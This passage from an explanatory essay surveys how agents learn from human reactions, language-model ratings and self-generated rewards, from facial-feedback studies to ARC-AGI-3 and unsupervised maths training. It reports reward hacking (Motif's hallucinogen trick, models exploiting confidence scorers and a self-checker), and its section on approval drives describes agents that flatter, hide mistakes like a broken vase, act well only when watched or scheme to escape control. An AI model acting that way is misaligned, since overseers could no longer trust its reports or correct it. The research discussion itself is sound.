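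A neural network then learned to predict the reward from facial movements and head motion just before and after each event. It ranked the objects significantly better than chance on recordings it hadn't seen. Its input contained nothing about the game itself, which allowed Cui and colleagues to use it in two further tests:

- Ten new people watched the taxi live. The agent kept a probability for each way of matching the three known rewards to the three objects, updated these from the viewer's face, and drove according to the most likely one. In nine of the ten sessions, it earned more than a policy that acted at random. In seven, it ended up favouring a set of rewards that leads to the best behaviour.
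- Fourteen of the original viewers watched a robot arm that was supposed to put cans in a recycling bin. The researchers averaged the network's readings over all the viewers and used them to rank eight attempts, which gave a τ of 0.70.

There are only six ways to match three rewards to three objects, so the taxi needed less than three bits of information from each viewer. A household robot would have to consider far more possible tasks. Ada also wouldn't sit and watch it as the paid viewers did. She might smile at a text message while the robot drops a plate, and the robot would have to work out that her smile had nothing to do with the plate.

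During the first task, the researchers knew what was good and used that knowledge to interpret the faces. The resulting network may not work for someone whose expressions differ from the original viewers'. Cui and colleagues note that a smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration.

### When the meaning of a signal is unknown

Some people's signals have no agreed meaning at all, such as the brain activity of someone who is learning to use a prosthetic arm. Xie, Langford and colleagues (2021), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning*, asked whether an agent could learn both what such signals mean and what to do. In each round, the agent sees a situation, takes an action and observes some feedback. A hidden reward of 1 or 0 lies behind the feedback, but the agent never sees it. They prove that an agent can succeed under three assumptions:

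- The feedback contains information about the hidden reward.
- Once we know the reward, the situation and the action tell us nothing more about the feedback. Ada's sound of approval has to be the same whichever toy the robot moved.
- Random actions usually fail.

Suppose a robot can put a toy in the basket or on the windowsill, and its owner, Ada, always either claps or hums afterwards. The robot doesn't know which sound means approval. Ada wants the toy in the basket and claps when she's pleased, so the robot hears claps for the basket and hums for the windowsill. Now suppose another robot's owner, Ben, wants the toy on the windowsill and hums when he's pleased. His robot hears the same sounds for the same places, so no method can work out from these sounds alone that Ada wants the basket and Ben wants the windowsill.

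The third assumption removes this ambiguity if there are enough places to choose from. Suppose there are four, and Ada accepts only the basket. A robot that acts at random hears a clap a quarter of the time. If random actions usually fail, the rare sound probably means success.

Xie and colleagues turn this idea into an objective. The program looks for a policy π and a decoder ψ, which turns feedback into an estimated reward between 0 and 1. It chooses the pair for which the policy's decoded reward exceeds that of random actions by the largest amount. Under the second assumption, this difference equals

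$$\big(V(\pi) - V(\pi_{\text{random}})\big)\,\Delta\psi$$

V is the true success rate, and Δψ is the decoder's average output after successes minus its average output after failures. A perfect decoder has a Δψ of 1, and one that is exactly backwards has −1. But the worst policy combined with a backwards decoder can also look good, because two negative numbers multiply to give a positive one.

| Places Ada accepts | Success rate of random actions | Objective for the right meaning | Objective for the reversed meaning |
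|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 of 4 | 25% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 of 4 | 75% | 0.25 | 0.75 |

In the last row, Ada is happy with anything except the windowsill. Claps are now common and hums are rare, so the program treats humming as approval and gets steadily more reliable at putting every toy on the windowsill. This could easily happen in a house, where many wishes amount to "anywhere but there".

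Breaking the second assumption can also mislead the program. If one of the four places is a bin with a noisy lid, the robot hears a clatter a quarter of the time when it acts at random, and it can produce the clatter on demand. It could easily mistake the clatter for approval.

Xie and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits. The program named the digit in each image, then received an image of a one if it was right or a zero if it was wrong. It was not given the meaning of either feedback image. With 60,000 examples, it reached 82.2% accuracy. A program that received the true reward reached 85.6%, and one that received the correct answers reached 90.6%.

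Sorting the feedback into groups isn't enough in general, as a thought experiment with ten versions of the digit task shows. In version 3, the program sees a three when it's right and any other digit when it's wrong, and the other versions work the same way with their own digits. Random guesses are right a tenth of the time, so in every version each digit appears equally often in the feedback. The program has to look at which actions lead to which feedback to discover that it can make one particular digit appear every time.

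Later work relaxes the second assumption. In *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-inclusive Feedback* (2022), the feedback may also depend on the action. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback*, by Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), allows different people to express the same judgement in different ways and extends the method to tasks with several steps in which the feedback comes at the end. Their program tries to infer the last action from the feedback. In the example with four places, a clap shows that the robot used the basket, while a hum leaves three possibilities. Approving feedback therefore reveals more about the action when good actions are rare.

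They still need to assume that, on average, fewer than half of the available actions can succeed. They say learning is impossible without some assumption that separates a reward of 1 from a reward of 0. In some situations, every action may also get the same response, such as when an assistant can only reply "I don't know". The designer then can't tell from the feedback whether the situation is good or bad, and has to supply its value.

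### A built-in sense of better and worse

*Online Reward-Punishment Learning from Fixed-Channel Perceptual Event Streams without Environment Rewards* (Li, June 2026) describes an agent that appears to avoid this requirement. The agent receives only observations, such as images and readings for pain or energy, and learns which of its actions are good. In a small test world, a medicine caused the same immediate pain whether it helped or harmed the agent, and its effect depended on a pattern the agent could see. The agent chose the best action 97.9% of the time, compared with 0.6% for an agent rewarded for prediction error.

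However, the agent has a fixed rule for what counts as good. After each action, the program compares its predictions with what happens over the next few steps. It gives a positive value if the prediction errors shrink and a negative one if they persist or grow, and it subtracts the value of doing nothing. Li found that changing the size of the rule's coefficients left more than 92% of the agent's top choices unchanged, while reversing the rule's sign changed all of them.

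Li's agent therefore learns which actions lead to a return to predictability, but the designer decided that this is good. The rule worked on two standard tasks with hidden rewards. In the taxi-driving task, the agent succeeded 99.9% of the time, though its observations include the passenger's destination. In the pole-balancing task, it lasted about three times as long as an agent rewarded for prediction error, but it solved the task in only 55% of cases on average.

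The experiments had no human teacher, so they provide no evidence that such an agent could learn what a person wants. A robot with this rule might restore order after a disturbance, but it couldn't tell from the rule alone whether Ada wants things in the basket or on the windowsill.

### Late reactions

Even a robot that can interpret a smile has to work out what the person was reacting to. By the time Ada reacts to a toy landing in the basket, the robot may already be rolling away. Cui and colleagues point out that people also react early, when they see something is about to happen.

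Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, developed a widely used way of handling the delay, called TAMER. A person watches the agent and signals approval or disapproval, usually by pressing a button. This gives the agent a number, so it is extrinsic reward, but a smile or a frown would raise the same problem. The method works as follows:

1. The program spreads each signal over the agent's recent actions, according to how likely each one is to have prompted it.
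2. A model learns to predict how much the person would approve of each action in each state.
3. The agent takes the action with the highest predicted approval.

*Deep TAMER* (2017) used neural networks for the model and, in one version, assumed that every delay between 0.28 and 4 seconds was equally likely. An action that began 1.5 seconds before the button press and ended 1 second before it then gets 0.5/3.72, or about 13%, of the credit. An action that began less than a quarter of a second before the press gets none, because nobody reacts that fast. In the video game Bowling, agents trained this way outperformed their human trainers after 7 minutes and an expert player after 15. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) combined TAMER with trainers' facial expressions, and Cui and colleagues note that its results suggest an agent could learn from expressions alone.

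TAMER ignores future reward, which is equivalent to setting the discount factor to 0. Knox and Stone reason that an attentive person has already thought about the consequences. Ada can approve when the robot grips a block because she knows that gripping leads to the basket, so the robot doesn't need to pass value back from the basket one state at a time. This works only if she gives feedback along the way. If she smiles only when the block lands, the robot credits just its last few seconds of behavior and learns nothing about gripping.

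### Praise for what comes next

TAMER treats every signal as a judgement of something the agent has already done. Thomaz found that people don't always use rewards this way. In her first experiment with Sophie, the simulated cook learning to bake a cake, 18 people could attach a score to a particular object and were told that these scores were feedback.

Fifteen of the 18 people gave scores to an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf. They apparently meant that Sophie should pick it up next, since leaving an empty bowl on the shelf isn't a step toward a cake and a positive score would make no sense as feedback. Eight people gave fewer than half of their object scores to the last object Sophie had used.

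The learning program credited each score to the previous action, even when the person had scored an object. If Sophie had just put down the eggs when someone rewarded the bowl, she became more likely to put them down again. Many people noticed that scoring objects made no difference and stopped doing it. A separate channel for suggestions, like the clicks that Thomaz later added for Sophie, avoids this confusion. It's harder to separate suggestions from feedback in a face, because an encouraging smile before an action can look like a satisfied one after it.

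People also changed how they taught as the session went on. They gave 0.77 scores per action on average, and the rate rose over the first three quarters of training, although Thomaz had expected them to lose interest. Several said they gave more scores once they saw that Sophie was learning from them. Knox and Stone suspect that trainers also raise their standards as an agent improves, so the same behaviour gets less praise later. If so, a robot can't conclude from a missing smile that its behaviour has got worse.

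### Going in circles for approval

On average, 69.8% of the scores people gave Sophie were positive. Most people already favoured positive scores in the first quarter of training, before Sophie was doing much right. Some said they thought encouragement would help it learn.

This kindness can teach an agent not to finish its task. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call this the problem of "positive circuits". Suppose Ada gives the robot 1 point for each step toward the basket and −0.5 for each step away, and the session ends when the toy goes in. The robot is one step from the basket. If it finishes, it earns 1 more point. If it steps back and forth forever, its return is

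$$\frac{\gamma - 0.5}{1-\gamma^2}$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, this is about 24.6, so the robot keeps stepping back and forth. With 0.75, the value Thomaz used for Sophie, it is only 0.57 and the robot finishes. With 0, only the immediate loss of half a point for stepping back counts.

A similar incentive gave curious video-game agents a reason to stay alive, but here it gives the robot a reason to avoid success.

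The problem may explain why earlier programs that learned from human reward typically used low discount factors. Knox and Stone found that values such as 0.7 or 0.75 were typical, whereas programs that learn from a written reward rarely use a value below 0.9. One of these human-reward systems used 0.99, but its time steps lasted 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only 13% of its value.

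An agent with a short horizon depends on people to judge every step. As another remedy, Knox and Stone let the task continue after each success. If the robot immediately gets another toy to put away, finishing no longer ends the approval it receives. With this change, they trained the first agents to learn successfully from human reward with a long horizon, and these agents gained a higher-level understanding of the task. But when the program updated its values mostly for states near the agent, as it would probably have to in a large world, positive bias caused problems even in tasks that continued.

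Knox and Stone distinguish the agent's learning objective, such as maximizing future approval, from the task the trainer has in mind. The robot circling the basket does very well on its learning objective but fails at the trainer's task, and a better learning algorithm would only make it circle more reliably.

### Whether an AI should want approval

Some researchers ask whether a much more capable AI should have a lasting drive to win approval, as people seem to, beyond using approval to learn a single task. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain produces motivation, discusses such drives in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He models the brain as a reinforcement learning system whose reward has many terms. Some terms reward eating when hungry or penalize pain, and others are social instincts, including roughly a "drive to feel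 liked / admired".

Byrnes's post responds to a 2025 essay by David Silver and Richard Sutton, who expect future AI to learn mainly from its own experience. They suggest that such a system could adjust its reward function when people show signs of concern, before a badly chosen goal does serious damage. Byrnes agrees that powerful AI may consist of reinforcement learning agents, but strongly disagrees that anyone already knows how to make such agents care about people's wishes or welfare.

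A reasonable argument for a social drive is that a robot that wanted Ada's approval could respond to wishes she never wrote down, whereas a written reward covers only what its author thought of. The robot might leave a stranger's bag alone because it expects her to disapprove, even though the contents are new to it. It could also adapt if she changed her mind about the basket. In people, such drives can lead to more than performing for an audience. A child who first tells the truth to please a parent may grow into an adult who tells it even when nobody would find out about a lie. Byrnes suggests that in people the reward can also come from thoughts, such as imagining how a friend would feel about a plan, so it can still operate when the friend is away.

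The case against the drive begins with its simplest design, which rewards signs of approval such as smiles and kind words. Byrnes calls rewards like these "behaviorist rewards" in *Reward Function Design*, meaning that they depend only on visible actions and the state of the world, not on what the agent is thinking. An agent can earn them by doing what people want, but also by flattering people, hiding its mistakes or behaving well only when someone is watching. It loses nothing if it breaks a rule and nobody notices. Byrnes worries that a powerful agent would learn to scheme, which he defines as pretending to be cooperative while secretly looking for a chance to escape control or do serious harm. If the agent never found a chance, it would always look perfectly cooperative.

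One reply is that an agent trained with a reward need not come to want the reward itself. Alex Turner argued this in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, claiming that reward strengthens whatever habits of thought produced the rewarded behaviour. A robot that Ada praises for tidying might come to value tidy rooms and have no interest in making her smile by other means. This is more plausible if the robot never discovers those other means, but a curious robot is more likely to discover them because it tries things to see how people react. If it learns that a joke brings a bigger smile than an hour of tidying, its training will strengthen joking.

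A second proposal would avoid rewarding approval. The agent would instead treat a person's reactions as evidence about what they want, and then try to bring that about. It would gain nothing from a fake smile, because it would know that the smile isn't evidence of the person's wishes. In an exchange under *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes lists several doubts about this approach. An agent that learns its own model of the world has no labels showing which part of the model represents a person or their values. The agent might also tamper with its own reward. Once it has learned all it can about what someone wants, it may see no reason to keep deferring to them. Byrnes also isn't confident that an extremely capable AI would be any safer if it worked out a person's current wishes and adopted them as its own.

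The experiments with faces, buttons and claps cannot settle this dispute, because their agents were too limited to deceive anyone. They support one part of Byrnes's concern, since the robot circling the basket shows that an agent can pursue approval instead of the task without intelligence or ill will. The optimistic case relies on human social drives, which are evidence for both sides. Many people who want to be liked become kind, but many also flatter their bosses and cover up mistakes.

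The difference would matter most when Ada is out. Suppose her robot breaks a vase. She will frown when she gets home if it has left the pieces where they are, but smile if it has hidden them behind the bookcase and tidied the toys. A robot rewarded for her smile therefore learns to hide the pieces the next time it breaks something.

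## Language models as stand-in teachers and as learners that reward themselves

Ada's robot can't learn from her reactions while she is out, but a language model could stand in for her. Language models are neural networks trained on a large amount of human writing, including many descriptions of what people do with toys, vases and baskets. The robot's program could describe what the robot has just done, have the model rate how sensible that was, and use the rating as a reward.

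Language models can also be the learners. Some researchers train them on problems without an answer key and reward them for answers they give often or with high confidence.

### Turning a model's judgement into a reward

An agent rewarded for novelty will seek out many things that nobody would want. In 2023, Du, Watkins and colleagues introduced ELLM (Exploring with Large Language Models), a method that uses a language model to narrow the search. The program describes the agent's situation in words and prompts the model to suggest goals, such as chopping down a tree or drinking water in Crafter, the simplified Minecraft from Lidayan's study. It then describes what the agent did and compares this with the suggestions. The agent earns a reward for a close match, but only the first time it achieves that goal in an episode, so it can't keep collecting rewards by repeating one goal.

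For Motif, also from 2023, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues instead had a language model compare pairs of text messages from NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game, and choose the better one in each pair. They then trained a reward model on its choices, as they could have with a person's. An agent trained on this reward alone scored higher in the game than one trained on the game score itself.

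Motif also led to a case of reward hacking. In one task, the agent received the Motif reward and a reward for finding a character called the Oracle. It learned to look for a hallucinogen, because a hallucinating player sees creatures as other creatures, and the program that checked for success counted anything that looked like the Oracle.

A 2025 successor, MaestroMotif, uses more human guidance. A person describes several skills, such as going down to the next level of the dungeon, and a language model's comparisons provide a separate reward for each. A language model then writes code that combines the skills to carry out longer tasks.

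A smaller experiment shows how uncertain the benefit can be. Quadros, Silva and Alves (2025), in *LLM-Driven Intrinsic Motivation for Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent in a small grid world where it had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a green square. The environment gave a reward only at the green square. After every step, the program told a language model, Llama 3.2, what the agent's mission was and which objects it could see. The model rated from 0 to 10 how much the new state helped. The agent's total reward was

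$$r = r_{\text{task}} + \beta_1\, r_{\text{novelty}} + \beta_2\, r_{\text{rating}}$$

where the two βs are weights.

Quadros and colleagues report that this combination did significantly better than either intrinsic reward alone. Their individual runs make the comparison with novelty less clear. Without the ratings, one agent usually scored above 0.6, another reached 0.2 to 0.4, and the third stayed near zero. With the ratings, two agents reached 0.3 to 0.5 and the third stayed below 0.2. Because luck made such a large difference, three runs each are too few to tell whether the ratings helped.

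The ratings could even have held an agent back. They depend on what the agent can see, so an agent that stands still in front of the key might get a good rating at every step, like the robot that circles the basket for approval.

### Whose intentions the reward expresses

In the grid world, the mission came with the environment, so the ratings reflected the intentions of whoever wrote the mission. The language model only turned that stated task into more frequent feedback. If the mission had been to avoid the green square, the ratings should have been different.

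ELLM's suggestions reflect what people generally write about doing in such a situation and what the researchers put in the prompt (the text that tells the model what to do), rather than a particular person's wishes. Motif's prompt can be more or less specific. When Klissarov's group changed it to favour collecting gold or fighting monsters, the agents' behaviour changed accordingly.

Without such an instruction, the reward reflects the preferences of the people who wrote the text. Much of the writing about NetHack probably comes from keen players who want to survive and go deeper into the dungeon, so the reward would be little help to a player who wanted to see how many ways there are to die. Companies also train their models further to give answers the companies approve of, so a model's judgement about what is sensible partly reflects its developer's views.

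A language model can therefore help a robot guess what Ada probably wants, but the model has information about her in particular only if someone provides it.

### Working out the goal of an unfamiliar game

Language models can also be the agents that have to work out a task. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test of this designed by the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit. The test consists of small puzzle games on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and players have to find out what the controls do and how to win.

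The paper states that the agent is never told the objective. Models aren't told the specific objective, but the official prompt begins with "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win," so they know from the start that there is something to achieve. Each level also ends when the player wins it, which confirms a correct guess. The human testers received no instructions for the particular games, but they earned 5 dollars for each one they solved. According to *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), players infer both the mechanisms and the conditions for completing a level from what they see.

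The scores measure efficiency as well as success. For each level, the program divides a human baseline by the number of actions the AI took and squares the result. If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count more. A score below 1% therefore doesn't mean a model completed fewer than 1% of the levels.

When the full ARC-AGI-3 test came out in March 2026, the best models scored almost nothing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra nearly reached the maximum score in September. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100%. Both results came from a special setup. On the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

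| Model | Reported | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | March 2026 | Official prompt, no added tools | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | Official prompt, no added tools | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March 2026 | Official prompt, no added tools | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | Official prompt, no added tools | 0.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Provider adapter | 99.9% |
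| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | Standard | 70.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | Provider adapter | 100% |

The two setups differ in what a model retains. In the standard setup, it carries forward only the notes it saves. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported in July that similar changes tripled the scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The adapter gives no hints about how to win, so some of the earlier failures probably came from losing what the model had already worked out.

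### What the game scores show

Simple exploration can also win some of these games. In a 2025 competition with early versions of the games, the winning program scored 12.58% by training a small neural network to predict which actions would change the picture, and favouring those actions. Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025), in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, used an untrained program that mapped the states it had seen and the actions that connected them, and explored this map systematically. It typically solved 30 of 52 levels, far more than the language-model agents of the time.

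This works because a winning move takes the player to a new level whether or not the program understands why. Designers of Atari games helped curious agents in much the same way. GPT-6 Astra needed far less trial and error, and ARC Prize found that it used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The model wrote each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for planning its moves.

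But this isn't evidence that an agent can learn a person's intended task by training without reward, because the model already had most of what it needed before the game began. Its developers had trained it on human text, and modern reasoning models also go through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system that makes the difference between training and inference especially clear. A language model tries a few actions to test an idea about the rules, records confirmed rules and rejected ideas in files, and reads them again later. The system doesn't train any of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) on the test games, and it has no learned policy for exploring. It scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. One of the submissions used weights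 trained beforehand by reinforcement learning.

Some of the prior knowledge may also come from similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colour codes for an earlier ARC test although the prompt hadn't mentioned them, which suggests that the model's training data included a lot of material about that test. The games that count toward the official scores are private and deliberately unlike the public ones. This makes them hard to memorize, but models could still be trained on other games of the same general kind.

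The designers also made sure that people could work out the goals. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two finished every level. When many people got stuck at the same point, the designers looked for unclear mechanics and revised the game. A player who thinks like the testers therefore has a good chance of guessing the intended goal. Nobody has tested Ada's living room this way, and no new level appears there to show that the toys are in the right place.

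Working out how to win a game may also be quite different from working out what a user wants. Mowshowitz, who reviews new AI models, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty with "what did the user want me to do". This is one reviewer's impression, not a measurement, but it concerns the same model that scored 100%.

### Treating the most common answer as correct

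In ARC-AGI-3, players have to discover the task, but the game shows them when they have succeeded. When a maths problem has no answer key, the task is clear but nothing confirms a correct answer.

Developers normally train models on maths problems by having the model write several solutions and giving a reward of 1 to each one whose final answer matches the key. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, studied what happens without the key. One common substitute is a majority vote. The model solves the problem N times, and the program treats the most frequent answer as correct:

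$$r(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if solution } y \text{ gives the most frequent of the } N \text{ answers} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This reward is intrinsic because the program computes it entirely from the model's own output. In one respect it is the opposite of a curiosity reward based on prediction error, because it increases as the model's own answers become more predictable.

Training usually includes a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the model's previous behaviour. Suppose the model gives the most common answer with probability p. If training found the best possible balance between reward and penalty, the new probability would be

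$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

Let β be 1, so that e^{1/β} is about 2.72. Suppose the model answers 12 in 40% of its attempts, 15 in 35%, and something else in the rest. The first update raises the probability of 12 to 0.4 × 2.72 / (0.4 × 2.72 + 0.6), or about 64%. If we repeat the update, each time starting from the new probabilities, we get:

| Ideal updates | Answers 12 | Answers 15 | Other answers |
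|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 1 | 64% | 21% | 15% |
| 2 | 83% | 10% | 7% |
| 3 | 93% | 4% | 3% |

This calculation doesn't depend on which answer is correct. If 12 is correct, the model's accuracy on this problem rises from 40% to 93%. If 15 is correct, accuracy falls from 35% to 4%, and the model becomes much more confident in a wrong answer.

Real training moves only part of the way toward the ideal at each step. He et al. prove that the model still ends up always giving the answer that won the first vote, as long as that answer keeps winning and each step increases its probability. They call this sharpening, because it strengthens a preference the model already had. They also tested it on four problems, using 1,024 attempts per vote to keep the winner stable. The most common answer to each problem started with a share of about 7% to 15%, and after 50 steps all four shares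 were above 98%.

The winning answer varies more when there are few attempts. Most of their experiments used eight attempts, and when two answers have shares as close as 40% and 35%, the less common one would often win by luck. An early lucky win could then send training in a different direction.

### Rewarding confidence directly

Other methods skip the vote and reward the model for assigning high probabilities to the words it writes. He et al. show how similar rewards of this kind can fail in different ways.

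One method scores an answer by multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens (words or word fragments) that the model produces. At 90% per token, a ten-token answer gets 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, while a hundred-token answer gets about 0.00003. Models trained this way learned to write very short answers. Two other methods average the model's uncertainty over the whole answer, which removes the advantage of short answers. Models trained with these learned to repeat themselves, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict and lowers the average uncertainty.

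A fourth method, self-certainty, measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from a uniform distribution. Self-certainty and majority voting both deteriorated more slowly.

### Early gains and later collapse

He and colleagues ran their main experiments with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small language model, and about 17,000 maths problems. On three sets of competition problems, training on majority votes at first did as well as training on the true answers, and sometimes better. Later, the model's answers to the same problem agreed with each other more and more often, while its accuracy fell.

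They varied four settings for each of five intrinsic rewards, and the model eventually got worse under nearly every combination. Even with the most stable settings combined, it collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

To see what happens to individual answers, they also trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding confidence instead of using a vote. The model's preferred answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in whatever answer it had preferred at the start.

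The number of training problems made a large difference:

| Training problems | Result after 600 steps |
|---|---|
| 32 or 128 | Stable |
| 512 to 16,384 | Accuracy collapsed |

The experiment doesn't show where the limit lies between 128 and 512 problems, and it may differ for other models. He and colleagues suggest that a model can fit a few problems by making small, local changes, whereas thousands of problems push its overall behaviour in a new direction. With 512 problems, the model moved about twice as far from its original behaviour as with 32.

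Another possible reason is that the reward stops changing the model once all eight attempts at each problem agree, because they then earn the same reward. The model can reach this point fairly soon with 32 problems, but with 17,000 there are almost always some on which its attempts still disagree, so training keeps moving it toward a single answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

Using a larger model didn't prevent the collapse. Qwen3-4B-Base failed sooner than the 1.7-billion-parameter version, and an 8-billion-parameter model from another family failed about 40 steps before its 3-billion-parameter relative. What a model had already learned seemed to matter more than its size. Across seven models, those that lasted longer before collapsing also gained more from ordinary training with true answers. He and colleagues therefore suggest a short run without answers as a low-compute way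 to choose which model to train.

### Evidence for lasting gains

TTRL, the best-known majority-vote method, did better than the model's own initial majority vote, although the sharpening result might suggest that this is impossible. Yuxin Zuo, first author of the paper that introduced TTRL, also helped lead the work with He, and the newer paper includes a direct comparison on 30 competition problems.

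The researchers first gave two models 1,024 attempts at each of 30 problems and took the majority answer, which was right 37.3% of the time for the smaller model and 50.8% for the larger one. They then trained the models on the same problems, using majority votes in place of the correct answers. After training, single attempts were right 48.9% and 68.1% of the time, so the models had learned to do more than copy the original votes.

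This is consistent with the theorem, which covers one problem at a time and assumes that the model's majority answer never changes. When a model trains on many problems, what it learns from one can change its majority answer on another. He and colleagues saw this happen even when the majority answers were wrong. They chose 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was nearly always incorrect and trained it on those answers. The model became more confident in its wrong answers, yet it improved on two sets of competition problems outside the training data.

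That improvement can't have come from learning the right answers to the 32 problems. More orderly output after training may partly explain it. Another research group, which He and colleagues cite, argues that early gains come from learning the correct format for an answer. If so, those gains should stop once the model has learned the format. The TTRL comparison also has limits. On 30 problems, the smaller model averaged between three and four more correct answers after training, and models of this family may have already seen some of the test problems.

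In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) reported that training a model on self-certainty, a measure of confidence in its answers, matched training with true answers on maths tests and carried over better to writing code. When a fixed copy of the original model measured confidence, the model being trained learned to raise its score by adding an easy, already solved problem to its answers. Training stayed stable in their experiments when the current version measured its own confidence instead.

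The results of He and colleagues partly support this. Self-certainty stayed stable throughout their test, whether the model made few or many attempts at each problem, but it improved little. For one model that had already learned from worked solutions, more than 80% of majority-vote rewards were accurate throughout training. These runs therefore don't establish that every intrinsic method eventually collapses, although the methods that stayed stable might have collapsed with longer training. For now, intrinsic rewards seem most reliable when training is brief and uses a small set of problems that the model already partly understands.

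### Checks from outside the model

A model's confidence changes during training, but a calculator gives the same answer to 3 × 5 + 7 however confident the model is. He and colleagues see more promise in checks like this. For many tasks, checking a solution is much easier than finding one. A program can test a proposed integral by calculating its value at a few points, run code on test cases, or check each step of a formal proof.

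They tried one such task, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 22, one solution is 3 × 5 + 7. The model wrote a solution and then, using a separate prompt, checked whether it was correct. Using this check as the reward worked much better than rewarding confidence. A version of the model that had already learned to follow instructions improved from just over 60% accuracy to more than 80%.

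The checker was still the same language model, so it could make mistakes. In the runs with less well-trained models, the reward's accuracy fell at around step 200, as the solver found ways to exploit the checker, and then recovered. A calculator would have been a more reliable checker. A compiler, which translates code into a form that a computer can run, is similarly reliable at detecting errors in the code, but code that compiles can still do something other than what the programmer wants.

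Test cases check more than a compiler does, but someone has to choose them. If they include only lists of three numbers, a program that fails on longer lists can still earn the full reward. A reward from a compiler or a set of tests is also extrinsic. Because no person has to label each answer, He and colleagues call such training unsupervised, but people build their intentions into the checks.

People also supply the tasks in most training on majority votes. Each of the 17,000 maths problems specifies what to find, so the model lacks only confirmation of whether its answer is right. Some systems also remove part of this help. In R-Zero, one model writes problems and another solves them, and the first gets the highest reward when the second is about 50% confident in its answer. This resembles the fishing robot choosing its own practice goals. Training this way can make the solver better at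 a broad range of problems, but it doesn't show which ones people need solved.

Outside mathematics, the request itself can be unclear. Suppose Ben tells his robot to tidy up, and its language model writes eight plans. Five put the toys in a basket, two on a shelf and one on the windowsill. Training on the majority vote would reward the basket plans until the model wrote nothing else. This would remove the disagreement among the plans, which could have prompted the robot to ask Ben where he wanted his toys.
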